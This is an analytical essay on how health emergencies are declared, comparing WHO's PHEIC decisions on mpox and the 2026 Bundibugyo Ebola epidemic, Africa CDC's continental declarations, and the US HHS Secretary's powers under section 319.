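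Later events supported the opponents on one point. They had doubted that a PHEIC would help West and Central African countries build up the laboratories and surveillance they lacked. Two years later Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, said that Africa "didn't get appropriate support" during the emergency.

According to ScienceInsider's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022), people familiar with the discussion said that support for a PHEIC came mainly from specialists in monkeypox and LGBT health, and opposition from members with a broader background in global health. If so, the people who knew the disease and the patients best were in the minority. The generalists may have known more about how governments react to declarations, but those reactions were not part of the definition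 the committee had to apply.

### How Tedros justified the decision

When he announced the PHEIC, Tedros based his reasons on the five matters in Article 12(4) and took them in order. According to the transcript published by WHO (2022), he said that:

1. information from countries showed that the virus had spread rapidly to many that had not seen it before;
2. the outbreak met the three criteria for a PHEIC;
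3. the committee had not reached a consensus;
4. the scientific evidence was insufficient and left "many unknowns";
5. the risk to health was moderate globally and high in Europe, there was a clear risk of further international spread, and the risk of interference with traffic was low for the moment.

His list differs slightly from the one in Article 12(4), which has the decision instrument in Annex 2 where he cited the three criteria from Article 1. The slip made no difference, because a PHEIC has to meet the Article 1 definition anyway, and for an unusual disease spreading between countries, the answer to at least two of the instrument's four questions is clearly yes.

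In July 2022 Tedros counted the unknowns among his reasons to act, whereas Houssin had given imprecise information as a reason to wait in January 2020. Ryan said that Tedros was "reflecting that uncertainty in his determination". The Independent Panel had recommended this kind of precaution in 2021, at least for respiratory infections.

A more critical commentary from the Paragon Health Institute, an American policy group, compared Tedros to a general fighting the last war, in his case COVID-19. Mpox does spread far less easily than COVID-19, so a few weeks' delay would probably have done less harm. But Tedros could justify the decision without appealing to precaution, because cases had risen almost fivefold in a month and the virus had already crossed dozens of borders.

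The Director-General said less about the majority's arguments. He responded to their concern about stigma by calling on governments to protect the rights of the people affected. He also told reporters that the outbreak could be stopped "with the right strategies in the right groups", which was close to the opponents' own argument that no declaration was necessary. He did not explain why he rejected their view that WHO's existing alerts and guidance were enough. A Director-General who overrules most of the advisers ought to answer their main objections in writing, though no rule requires it.

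### Why everyone knows the count

The Regulations do not provide for an Emergency Committee to vote, and WHO's reports of the two meetings do not give the number of members on each side. The counts are public because Tedros gave them to journalists. He had already disclosed the June split of 11 to three when Helen Branswell of STAT, an American health news site, asked him for the new one on 23 July. He said nine members were against and six in favour, which adds up to the 15 who took part.

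Tedros insisted that these were not votes. He said the committee goes round the table to sense where the majority lies, because a vote would mean a decision and "the committee doesn't decide". Members must keep their discussions confidential, but a total without names does not reveal who said what. Journalists still called it a vote. Burki (2022), in *What does it mean to declare monkeypox a PHEIC?*, wrote that the committee had "voted 9-6" against recommending a PHEIC.

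WHO officials were also reluctant to call the decision an override. Ryan said that Tedros was "not going against the committee", because it had reached no consensus. Tedros described himself as a "tie-breaker", although the committee had split nine to six. ScienceInsider replaced a headline that said he had "rejected" the committee's advice, and explained that, according to WHO, the committee had given no advice.

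This account depends on how much agreement counts as a consensus. In June, three members in favour did not prevent a consensus against a declaration, but six did in July. In January 2020 the members were evenly divided over COVID-19, yet WHO still reported that they had advised it was not a PHEIC. By that standard, the nine-to-six split against declaring mpox a PHEIC should easily have counted as advice. It seems fairest to say that Tedros overruled the majority but had no formal advice to reject. The Regulations allowed him to overrule a majority or reject formal advice.

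The published count of members' views let people see how far the Director-General had departed from his advisers and hold him responsible for it. Otherwise, they would have known only that the committee had failed to agree.

### Did the override weaken the committee?

Most of the legal and public health specialists who commented approved of the decision. Gostin told Healio (2022), a medical news site, that it was "professionally and politically courageous", and told ScienceInsider that he found the committee's failure to agree "baffling". The Lancet's editorial *Monkeypox* (2022) called the decision "a brave one". Boghuma Titanji, a virologist at Emory University, said that the decision would have been right a month earlier.

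Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics, who studies the history of these declarations, was more troubled. She told ScienceInsider that governments "need to trust that the process is the same each time". According to VaccineNation's *Emerging emergencies require top authority*, she and Mark Eccleston-Turner later argued in *The Lancet* that the decision showed WHO to be a "politically engaged actor" committed to protecting marginalised groups from technical bodies. That is a generous description of overruling experts, and the same freedom would be less attractive if a Director-General used it to protect a powerful government.

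Committee members seem to have been upset, though their complaints did not become public. ScienceInsider reported tense exchanges by email and text message among people who attended the July meeting.

An override could damage the committee if good experts stopped serving, or if members began giving the Director-General the advice they thought he wanted. The members kept working, and on 20 October they agreed by consensus that the outbreak still met the criteria, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). Some opponents may have changed their minds as the outbreak grew. Burki reports more than 26,000 confirmed cases by 4 August, around the time the United States declared its own emergency. Others may have thought that cancelling a three-month-old emergency would send a worse signal than never declaring it. So the October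 consensus does not prove that Tedros was right in July, or that the members were deferring to him.

A better argument is that the separation of roles worked. If a Director-General always follows the committee, its unelected members decide in practice. In July 2022 the experts could say what they thought, WHO published their reasons, and one official answered for the result. This is still a single case, and the Director-General overruled the committee in order to declare an emergency. No Director-General has yet refused to declare one that a committee advised, which would be a harder test. The first mpox PHEIC ended on 11 May 2023.

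### A second declaring body

Mpox kept spreading in Africa. Chatham House's *The global response to the mpox outbreak in Africa* (2024) criticised WHO for declaring an emergency in 2022 only after cases surged in richer countries, though African nations had already been reporting them. By August 2024 a new variant, clade 1b, was spreading in eastern Congo and neighbouring countries. Africa CDC had counted 17,541 cases and 517 deaths on the continent that year, nearly all of them in Congo. Cases were up 160 per cent on the same period of 2023.

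In July 2022 African leaders approved a statute that lets Africa CDC declare a "public health emergency of continental security" (PHECS). Under Article 3(e), it does so "in close consultation with affected Member States". Kaseya first used the power on 13 August 2024. In the speech published by Africa CDC, he said at least 600 people had taken part in the consultations, including ministers, vaccine manufacturers and WHO's Director-General.

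His main scientific advisers were a 20-member Emergency Consultative Group. According to allAfrica's *Mpox Outbreaks in Africa Constitute a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security*, 15 of them met on 12 August, expanded the statute's definition of a continental emergency, and drew up criteria in nine areas, from the severity of the disease to "political considerations". They then applied the criteria to mpox. Writing the criteria when they already knew the case was a weakness, even if mpox would probably have met any reasonable set. Listing politics was at least candid, since WHO's committees have weighed political consequences that were not among their criteria.

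The group's chair, the South African epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim, said its advice was unanimous, according to *Africa CDC declares public health emergency for mpox* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. But Evaborhene (2026), in *From PHEIC to PHECs*, a largely sympathetic study of the new power, notes that Africa CDC has not disclosed how the group weighted its criteria, what decision rule it used or how its members were chosen.

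WHO's committee met the next day. CIDRAP's *WHO declares global public health emergency for mpox surge in Africa* reported that the committee's 15 members were also unanimous. Tedros declared a PHEIC that evening.

| | Africa CDC | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 3(e) of its 2022 statute | Article 12 of the Regulations |
| Experts met | 12 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 |
| Advice | Unanimously for an emergency | Unanimously for an emergency |
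| Declaration | 13 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 |
| Position in September 2025 | Advisers wanted to keep the emergency | Emergency ended |

### What two declarations did for speed and clarity

Africa CDC declared its emergency at most a day before WHO, whose committee was already scheduled to meet. The editorial *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia* noted the short gap between the declarations while discussing whether PHEICs are political. Evaborhene thinks it is unclear whether Africa CDC influenced WHO. Africa CDC could have done so, since an African emergency without an international one would have revived the complaints of 2022, but the case for a PHEIC was strong anyway.

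The two sets of advisers were not fully independent either. Dimie Ogoina, the Nigerian infectious disease specialist who chaired WHO's committee, was also on Africa CDC's list of consultative group members. Both groups looked at largely the same data, so their unanimous agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two independent panels.

The weeks of consultation probably did more than the continental declaration itself to secure money and vaccine. In his speech, Kaseya described the US$10.4 million from the African Union as already obtained, and he signed the agreement for 200,000 vaccine doses on the day of the declaration. Evaborhene, however, cites both as evidence that the declaration could mobilise resources quickly. WHO issued its temporary recommendations to countries on 19 August.

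Both organisations called for urgent help and opposed travel bans, so health ministers heard a consistent message, but it was less clear who was in charge. Kaseya said that the statute gave Africa CDC the mandate to "lead and coordinate" the response to either kind of emergency, though the paragraph he read out only mentions coordinating and supporting member countries. The two organisations settled this by agreeing to lead the response together, with one plan, budget and monitoring framework, according to WHO's *Mpox Continental Preparedness and Response Plan for Africa*. Under the plan, Evaborhene writes, Africa CDC leads on surveillance, laboratories, vaccination and logistics, while WHO keeps infection prevention and biosafety.

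### Ending one emergency and keeping the other

WHO and Africa CDC disagreed about when to end their mpox emergencies. In June 2025 WHO's committee unanimously advised continuing the PHEIC. On 2 September Africa CDC's group recommended keeping the continental emergency. WHO's committee met two days later, and on 5 September Tedros ended the PHEIC, citing a sustained fall in cases and deaths in Congo and other badly affected countries. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* lists five meetings during the 13-month PHEIC.

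The difference in geography does not explain the disagreement, because spread between African countries counts as international spread under the Regulations. According to Africa CDC (2025), the advisers in Africa also thought the declaration was essential to preserve political will and raise money, and warned that lifting it too early could cause complacency. Their concern was understandable after 2023, but by that reasoning an emergency could continue for as long as the response needed funding.

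Evaborhene reports that they also pointed to continuing surges of mpox in Ghana, Kenya, Liberia, Zambia and Tanzania, and new introductions in several other countries. They proposed a graded alert system, which would have let Africa CDC lower the alert level without ending the alert. WHO had a partial equivalent in its standing recommendations, which can remain in force after an emergency ends. It extended those on mpox to August 2026, according to *WHO ends Public Health Emergency of International Concern for mpox* (2025) by International SOS, a company that advises employers on travel risks.

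## What happened when the Director-General declared first and consulted afterwards?

In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although most of his committee opposed it. In May 2026 he declared one over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before he had a committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with him. No earlier Director-General had declared an emergency before consulting a committee, and the epidemic was the first to become a PHEIC under the amended Regulations.

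### Twelve days from the first report

The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species behind the epidemics of 2014 and 2018. Before 2026 it had caused only two known outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and in Congo in 2012. On 5 May, according to *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*, WHO received its first report of an unidentified, highly fatal disease in Ituri, a province in north-eastern Congo. On 15 May Congo declared an Ebola outbreak after a laboratory found the virus in eight samples, and Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller from Congo the same day. Tedros consulted both health ministers and announced the PHEIC early on 17 May, although a WHO outbreak notice dates the determination to 16 May.

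| | West Africa | Eastern Congo | Congo and Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to WHO | 25 March 2014 | 1 August 2018 | 5 May 2026 |
| First committee meeting | 6 August 2014 | 17 October 2018 | 19 May 2026 |
| PHEIC | 8 August 2014 | 17 July 2019 | 17 May 2026 |
| Days from report to PHEIC | 136 | 350 | 12 |
| Deaths by then | Nearly 1,000 | About 1,670 | 80 suspected |

Most of the time saved since 2014 came from a Director-General who was willing to act as soon as a laboratory had identified the virus, and little came from skipping the meeting. If Tedros had waited for the committee, he would have declared about two days later, or sooner if he had convened it on the Saturday, as Chan did over H1N1 in 2009. Africa CDC kept the usual order for its own continental emergency, consulting its expert group before declaring. It was still consulting on the day of the PHEIC, according to *Day Zero*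 (2026), a statement from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* records that Africa CDC declared on 18 May, one day after WHO.

### An argument from uncertainty

Tedros published his reasons in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which takes the three conditions of Article 1 in turn. The figures were small as of 16 May, with eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Ituri, and 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths reported across at least three health zones. Two travellers from Congo had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours of each other, with no apparent link. At least four health workers had died of what looked like a haemorrhagic fever.

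The Director-General acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the virus and how far it had spread, but argued that the evidence pointed to a "potentially much larger outbreak" than officials were detecting. Eight of the first 13 samples, collected in various areas, were positive. Reports of suspected cases were rising, and people were dying in clusters across the province. Fighting, constant movement of people and a large network of informal clinics made further spread likely, and no country had approved a vaccine or treatment for this virus.

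The Kampala cases are the strongest part of this argument. If only a few dozen people in Ituri had caught the virus, it would be an odd coincidence for two unconnected people among them to fall ill in the same foreign city within a day. The share of positive samples is weaker evidence, because 13 is a small number and doctors tend to test the most obvious patients first. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO declaring the outbreak of Ebola Disease*, Daniela Manno of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine made a similar inference from the number of suspected cases before confirmation.

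Tedros was soon proved right about the size of the outbreak. By 20 May 2026, Congo had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones, according to his remarks to reporters, published by WHO (2026). Some of that rise came from doctors looking harder, which fits his argument that the outbreak was probably larger than the detected cases showed. He had based that judgment on the little he knew, and anyone could check his reasoning.

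The speed produced one error. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, about 1,700 kilometres from the outbreak. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day. The justification for a PHEIC did not depend on the Kinshasa case, but an outbreak in a city of that size would have been far more alarming. A committee that met on 19 May would have seen only the corrected version.

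The statement also settles, in practice, how WHO reads Article 12. Tedros said he had considered, "inter alia", information from the two countries, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with traffic. His list omits two of the five matters in Article 12(4), the decision instrument and the committee's advice. The words "inter alia" mean he may have used the instrument without mentioning it, but there was no advice yet to consider. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reports that Tedros told the World Health Assembly that week that he had acted under Article 12, and that WHO maintained the declaration was in line with the Regulations.

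### Why it was not a pandemic emergency

Tedros also determined that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert. He gave no separate reasons, so the explanation has to be inferred from the definition and the facts.

The part of the definition that the epidemic most clearly failed to meet was wide spread to and within several countries, or a high risk of it. In May, Uganda had two cases, both in people who had come from Congo, and by 22 May none of their contacts was known to have caught the virus. WHO's staff rated the risk as very high in Congo, high in Uganda and the neighbouring countries, and low everywhere else. The "high" regional rating is close to the definition's wording but referred to cases crossing borders, and a few imported cases are not wide spread within several countries. People also catch Ebola mainly from patients who are already ill, so a country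 that finds its first patients quickly can usually stop it.

The epidemic in Congo fitted other parts of the definition better as the months went by, with hospitals in the affected areas struggling and plain social disruption. But all the conditions must hold together, and they refer to several countries. In August the committee again advised that the epidemic was a PHEIC and not a pandemic emergency, and Tedros agreed, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). A virus that overwhelmed hospitals in a dozen countries could qualify even though a deadlier one that killed many thousands of people in a single country might not.

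### What the committee added

The committee had less to decide than its predecessors. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg of the University of Pretoria, told reporters that its "prime aim was to support the decision" and to consider whether there was a PHEIC and a pandemic emergency, according to Anderson (2026) in Health Policy Watch, a Geneva news site. In WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), Tedros wrote that the committee's advice "aligned with" his determination. The record includes no count of opinions and no dissent, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member had doubts.

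The committee's main work was on the recommendations. Tedros could declare a PHEIC without the committee, but he still needed its views before issuing temporary recommendations, so the PHEIC had none for its first five days. In the meantime, he issued a list headed "WHO advice" and promised to refine it after the committee had met. Countries also waited five days for temporary recommendations in August 2024, when the mpox committee met on the day of the declaration.

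| Published | Committee met | Main additions | Advice on travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Not yet | First list of measures, from contact tracing to safe burials | No border closures or travel limits; no entry screening outside the region |
| 22 May | 19 May | National emergency declarations, alerts investigated within 24 hours, safe corridors for health teams | No flight suspensions or refusals of entry; discourage travel to affected areas |
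| 24 August | 18 August | One national plan, faster entry for foreign staff and supplies, an investigation of each death outside treatment centres | New section on movement inside Congo |
| 27 November | 17 November | Faster trials, better security, safer injections in clinics | Targeted screening of travellers who may have been exposed; no unnecessary flight limits |

The list of 17 May was already detailed, and many of its items reappeared on 22 May with little change. The later version was more practical. It included a warning that GeneXpert, a common testing machine, could not detect Bundibugyo virus. Governments were told to give food, water and money to people whose movements they restricted, and to keep malaria treatment and maternity care running. Every country was also asked to report quarterly on what it had done.

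WHO's travel advice became less categorical. On 17 May it had written that border closures "have no basis in science". Five days later it wrote only that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time" of issue. By November it was advising targeted screening of travellers who might have been exposed, according to the Nigerian newspaper report *WHO demands faster vaccine trials as DR Congo death toll hits 5,900* (Tribune Online, 2026). Each position was defensible when WHO took it, but the categorical wording came before the experts had met. By then several governments had gone well beyond the advice, as the United States did within days.

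WHO marked each item in the August recommendations as new, modified or extended, so health ministries can see what changed. Several of the new items concern obstacles for foreign teams, such as immigration rules that kept them from rotating staff and customs procedures that held up supplies. It is hard to say how much of this came from the committee, because WHO's staff prepare the drafts and had learned a good deal by August.

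The advice also took longer to appear each time. WHO published it three days after the first meeting, six after the second and ten after the third, going by the date of the WHO (2026) announcement, although Tribune Online dates the November set to the 25th. Unless Tedros extended them, a strict count of the three-month limit means the May set lapsed on 22 August, two days before its replacement, and the August set lapsed on 24 November. Such a gap would not have stopped contact tracing, but it is careless in a system that relies on deadlines.

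### Weeks of spread before anyone knew

*The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* puts the period of undetected spread at about five weeks, and Anaïs Legand of WHO said on 20 May that the outbreak had probably begun "a couple of months ago". Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, both common in Ituri. According to Anderson, health workers' usual tests were designed for the Zaire species and missed the virus, and only the national laboratory in Kinshasa could identify it.

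Shao, Liu and Zhou (2026) point out in *One Health preparedness for Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* that tests for other Ebola viruses also missed Bundibugyo at first in the 2007 outbreak in Uganda. No rule about committees could have recovered the weeks lost this time, because the Director-General cannot act under Article 12 until somebody recognises the event. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros answered that WHO supports countries' work and does not replace it.

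Cases then grew faster than in any earlier Ebola epidemic:

| Date | Cases in Congo | Deaths in Congo |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 confirmed, 246 suspected | 80 suspected |
| 3 June | 344 confirmed | 60 confirmed |
| 23 August | 5,584 confirmed | 2,680 confirmed |
| Mid-November | More than 11,300 | More than 5,500 |
| 24 November | More than 12,000 | More than 5,900 |

The June figures come from a comment in *The Lancet*, *Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the August figures from Shao and colleagues. In November Tedros told the committee that the virus had reached 67 health zones across eight provinces. According to the Axadle news report *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*, health officials were recording 400 to 500 new infections a week, and the epidemic had grown about twice as fast in its first six months as the one in West Africa. About two-thirds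 of the confirmed deaths had occurred outside treatment centres, which means many patients were infectious at home or in ordinary clinics until they died.

### What a fast declaration could and could not change

Shao and colleagues compared the first weeks of the epidemics in West Africa and Congo, counting from WHO's first public report of each. Emergency decisions, coordination between countries and the choice of vaccines and drugs to test came sooner in Congo, in 2026. The researchers call this a real gain, but one "not consistently translated into timely field action".

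Among 129 confirmed patients, the median delay between first symptoms and sampling was 4.8 days and the mean 7.4. These figures combine the time patients waited before seeking care with the time clinics took to test them, so they do not show where the delay arose. At a hospital in Bunia, Ituri's capital, 37 of 157 staff members were admitted with symptoms of infection, and ten of those 37 were never tested. Others gave samples late because staff had lost their first samples or the results, or because the testing team had come late. A Director-General cannot fix such failures by declaring an emergency sooner.

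A declaration could not produce a vaccine either. IPPS tracks progress towards having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat, and it started counting on 17 May. On 20 May a WHO official expected the most promising vaccine to take six to nine months to reach trials. When the 100 days ended in late August, health officials were preparing to use Ervebo, the vaccine against the Zaire species, and to run a trial alongside. WHO (2026) noted that nobody knew whether Ervebo protected people against Bundibugyo virus.

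Violence was an even larger obstacle. Tribune Online reported that by November WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care in Congo since the declaration. Unpaid health workers were also in dispute with their employers.

The same PHEIC covered Congo and Uganda from the same day. Uganda's government postponed the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people, and the country recorded 20 cases, 15 of them imported. It detected no new case after 16 July, and WHO reported that the committee had commended its rapid control of the virus. ESCMID, the European society for infectious disease specialists, reports in its *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) that WHO and Africa CDC confirmed the end of Uganda's outbreak on 27 August. Uganda also had far fewer cases to begin with and no war in the affected area, so its success doesn't prove that the declaration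 worked. It does suggest that an early declaration helps most where a government can act on it.

Without the early declaration, help might still have arrived later and the epidemic might have grown even faster, though there is no comparable outbreak to test this against. We can conclude only that Tedros removed the delay that critics had complained of since 2014, and that another delay mattered more in 2026.

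### Approval, and some remaining doubts

Helen Clark, whose panel had criticised the slow initial response to COVID-19, approved at once, writing in *Statement by Helen Clark* that declaring before the committee met reflected "the gravity of the situation". Khabook, on Völkerrechtsblog, also praised the declaration for its speed and "procedural grounding", and criticised only the governments that cut funding or closed their borders to travellers. Titanji (2026), in *The Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Emergency and the erosion of global health security*, called the move unprecedented and a sign of the situation's seriousness.

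According to *Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease*, a comment in *The Lancet* by Phelan and colleagues called the PHEIC an "inflection point for solidarity and health equity" and observed that the affected communities are among the world's poorest, with little power to attract research money between outbreaks. That partly explains why there was no vaccine nineteen years after scientists first identified the virus.

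These writers said little against the change of order, probably because the case was easy. Both governments agreed, the virus had crossed a border, and the committee confirmed the decision within two days. The practice is harder to approve of in general. If the members had split evenly, as they did over COVID-19, Tedros would have had to keep an emergency that half his experts doubted, or begin the formal procedure for ending one he had just declared. Members who foresee that embarrassment have a reason to agree, and a chair who describes their task as supporting the decision makes the review look less independent.

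The Director-General can declare before consulting the committee only if the affected country agrees. This is a partial safeguard, because an objection from Congo or Uganda would have sent the question to the committee first. It does less to prevent needless alarms, since a government that badly needs foreign money may welcome one. It was therefore important that Tedros convened the committee straight away, though he did not have to.

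### No committee for the cruise ship

At first, another outbreak that month drew more attention than Ebola. *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), posted on 17 May on HIFA, an online forum for health workers, complained that the media were concentrating on a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, though one South American type, the Andes virus, can pass from person to person.

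The Director-General seems not to have convened a committee on the infection aboard the ship. Tribune Online counted 12 committees between 2007 and late November 2026, and the twelfth was on Ebola. Passengers going home can carry an infection to several countries, so the question was at least worth putting to a committee. There may have been a good reason not to convene one, since a ship's operator has a list of everyone on board, which makes contacts much easier to trace than in Ituri. But Tedros did not have to publish his reason, and neither did Chan in June 2014, whereas anyone can read and dispute Tedros's reasons for declaring an emergency over Ebola.

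## How does the United States declare a health emergency without a standing committee?

Under American law, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), a member of the President's cabinet, decides alone whether a public health emergency exists. The United States also acted without a committee during the 2026 Ebola epidemic. WHO Director-General Tedros declared the epidemic an emergency on 17 May, before he had a committee. A day later the United States, which had left WHO in January (Mother Jones, *America’s measles elimination status has been revoked*, 2026), barred most foreigners who had recently been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. No committee advised on that decision before or afterwards.

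### The test in section 319

The Secretary's power comes from section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Public health emergencies* (2011). To declare an emergency, the Secretary must determine, "after consultation with such public health officials as may be necessary", that "a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency" or that such an emergency "otherwise exists". The law's examples of the second kind are outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks, but Secretaries have mostly used the section for hurricanes, floods and wildfires.

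A determination ends after 90 days, or earlier if the Secretary declares the emergency over. The Secretary may renew it any number of times "on the basis of the same or additional facts", so it can be renewed without new facts. The Secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of each determination and each renewal.

Congress added the time limit and the notice in June 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The amendment history in a newer copy of the U.S. Code's *Public health emergencies* shows that Congress has since changed other parts of section 319 many times, but not the test for declaring an emergency.

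The American time limit is stricter than WHO's in one respect, because a section 319 declaration lapses if the Secretary does nothing, while a PHEIC does not.

### What the law leaves out

Section 319 does not define a public health emergency. The test is close to circular, because an emergency exists when the Secretary determines that one does. The three conditions for a PHEIC are vague, but critics could at least go through them one by one, as they did over Ebola in June 2019. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defined "public health emergency" for its own purposes in its 2017 quarantine rule, and included any event that WHO's Director-General had determined to be a PHEIC, but that definition does not bind the Secretary under section 319.

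The word "exists" is also flexible. *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*, from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that handles emergencies, explains that section 319 does not cover a potential emergency. But the Secretary may find that an emergency already exists before a storm reaches land or an outbreak begins, because people already have emergency needs.

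The law names no committee. The Secretary must make the determination "after" consulting public health officials, but decides which officials are necessary, and all of them may be the Secretary's own subordinates. ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* states the duty more weakly, advising that the Secretary "should consult with public health officials as necessary". A declaration made after consulting nobody would be hard to defend, but a telephone call to one CDC official would probably be enough.

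The Secretary also does not have to publish any advice or give reasons. The determination for Hawaii that HHS (2026) published is typical. In a single sentence, signed on 21 April 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined that an emergency had existed since 10 March because of storms, floods and landslides. He wrote that he had acted "after consultation with public health officials as necessary", without naming any of them. Nobody needs an expert's reasons to believe that a flood happened, but the same wording is also used for epidemics.

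### Separate decisions open separate powers

An American health emergency can involve several legal decisions, which different officials may make at different times. The main ones are as follows.

| Decision | Who decides | What it requires | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 declaration | HHS Secretary | Consultation and a finding that an emergency exists | Emergency funds, if Congress has supplied any; temporary staff; looser rules on reporting, grants and telemedicine |
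| Emergency use declaration | HHS Secretary | A finding of an emergency or threat, or of significant potential for one | Lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise unapproved medical products |
| PREP Act declaration | HHS Secretary | A finding of a present emergency or a credible risk of a future one | Protects makers and providers of named products from lawsuits |
| Section 1135 waiver | HHS Secretary | A section 319 declaration and a presidential emergency or disaster declaration | Relaxes rules of the public health insurance programmes and some privacy rules |
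| Border order under sections 362 and 365 | CDC Director | A finding of serious danger that people will bring in a listed disease | Suspends the entry of people from named countries |

A section 319 declaration adds less to the Secretary's powers than its name suggests. It allows the Secretary to make grants and sign contracts, but only in ways "consistent with" the department's existing powers. According to ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary*, the Secretary can help states control epidemics, support research, impose quarantine and deploy the national stockpile without a declaration. A declaration also gives access to a Public Health Emergency Fund, but ASPR notes that this applies only when Congress has put money in the fund, which has been almost empty for most of its existence.

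The more useful effects of a declaration are often small exceptions to other laws. HHS can hire people for up to a year without the usual competition. With the agreement of the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secretary can let doctors prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have seen only remotely. Volunteer health professionals get some protection from lawsuits during the first 90 days.

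Congress has also tied new duties to the declaration. In 2020 it required every laboratory to report its COVID-19 test results to HHS until the Secretary's emergency ended, so each renewal also extended the duty. Governments had similarly tied their H1N1 vaccine orders to WHO's phase 6.

Section 1135 of the Social Security Act probably matters most to hospitals. With a waiver, a hospital can be paid for treating patients on Medicare (for older people) or Medicaid (for people on low incomes) even when it cannot meet all the usual conditions. It can also move an unstable patient elsewhere under an emergency plan. These waivers need a presidential declaration as well as one under section 319. For COVID-19 they became available only on 13 March 2020, when Trump declared a national emergency, six weeks after the section 319 declaration.

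The HHS Secretary can issue an emergency use declaration without declaring a public health emergency under section 319. The Secretary can base it on his or her own finding, or on a finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security or of Defense about a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. The FDA then decides whether to authorize each product. In August 2014, HHS Secretary Sylvia Burwell relied on a 2006 Homeland Security finding so that the FDA could authorize unapproved diagnostic tests for Ebola.

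The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) of 2005 lets the Secretary shield companies, health workers and others from claims for harm that a covered product causes, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The Secretary may issue a declaration before an emergency begins, and the protection may continue after the emergency ends. In December 2024, more than a year and a half after the COVID-19 emergency ended, HHS extended its PREP Act declaration for the disease to the end of 2029.

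This separation lets an official use one power without the rest. It also makes the government's overall position hard to follow, because whether the United States has "declared an emergency" over a disease may depend on which law is meant.

### What Secretaries have declared

ASPR lists every section 319 declaration and renewal from Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 to a Washington State wildfire in August 2026. The list includes only four outbreaks of infectious disease: H1N1, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. Most other entries concern storms, floods, fires and an earthquake. One is for the presidential inauguration of January 2009, which shows how broadly a Secretary can interpret the undefined term "public health emergency".

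The table gives the outbreaks that WHO declared emergencies and on which the United States took at least one of the separate decisions.

| Outbreak | Section 319 declaration | Days after the PHEIC | Other US decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 | 26 April 2009, by acting Secretary Charles Johnson | 1 | Emergency use of drugs and tests, April 2009 |
| Ebola, West Africa | None | – | Emergency use of tests, August 2014; PREP Act declaration for vaccines, December 2014 |
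| Zika | 12 August 2016, for Puerto Rico only | 193 | Emergency use of tests, February 2016 |
| COVID-19 | 31 January 2020, by Alex Azar | 1 | Emergency use from February 2020; PREP Act declaration and border order, March 2020 |
| Mpox | 4 August 2022, by Xavier Becerra | 12 | Emergency use of vaccine, 9 August 2022 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | None listed by 7 August 2026 | – | Border order, 18 May 2026 |

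ASPR's list also has no entry for Ebola in eastern Congo in 2019 or for the mpox upsurge in Africa in 2024. Secretaries seem to use section 319 for outbreaks that are spreading inside the United States. That fits the powers it releases, such as waiving hospital rules, which would not help patients in Congo. In 2014 American hospitals treated a few people with Ebola, and two nurses in Texas caught it, but it spread no further.

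The American emergencies ended on different dates from WHO's. The last H1N1 renewal, in March 2010, ran out in June, while WHO's emergency lasted until August. The mpox declaration lapsed at the end of January 2023 after one renewal, more than three months before WHO ended its emergency. The COVID-19 emergency was renewed 13 times and ended on 11 May 2023, six days after WHO's.

The longest emergency on the list is about opioids, the class of drugs that includes heroin and fentanyl. Acting Secretary Eric Hargan declared it on 26 October 2017, and his successors had renewed it 35 times by June 2026. The renewal HHS (2026) published in March is again one sentence. It cites "the continued consequences of the opioid crisis" but includes no figures or account of what the emergency powers have achieved. A year earlier, Kennedy had extended the emergency while deaths from fentanyl were falling (NHPR,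 *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop*, 2025).

Falling deaths do not prove that the emergency should end, because the emergency powers may be helping. But if both rising and falling deaths justify renewal, the 90-day limit does little to restrict it. Polio has been a PHEIC even longer, but outsiders can dispute its committee's regular reviews.

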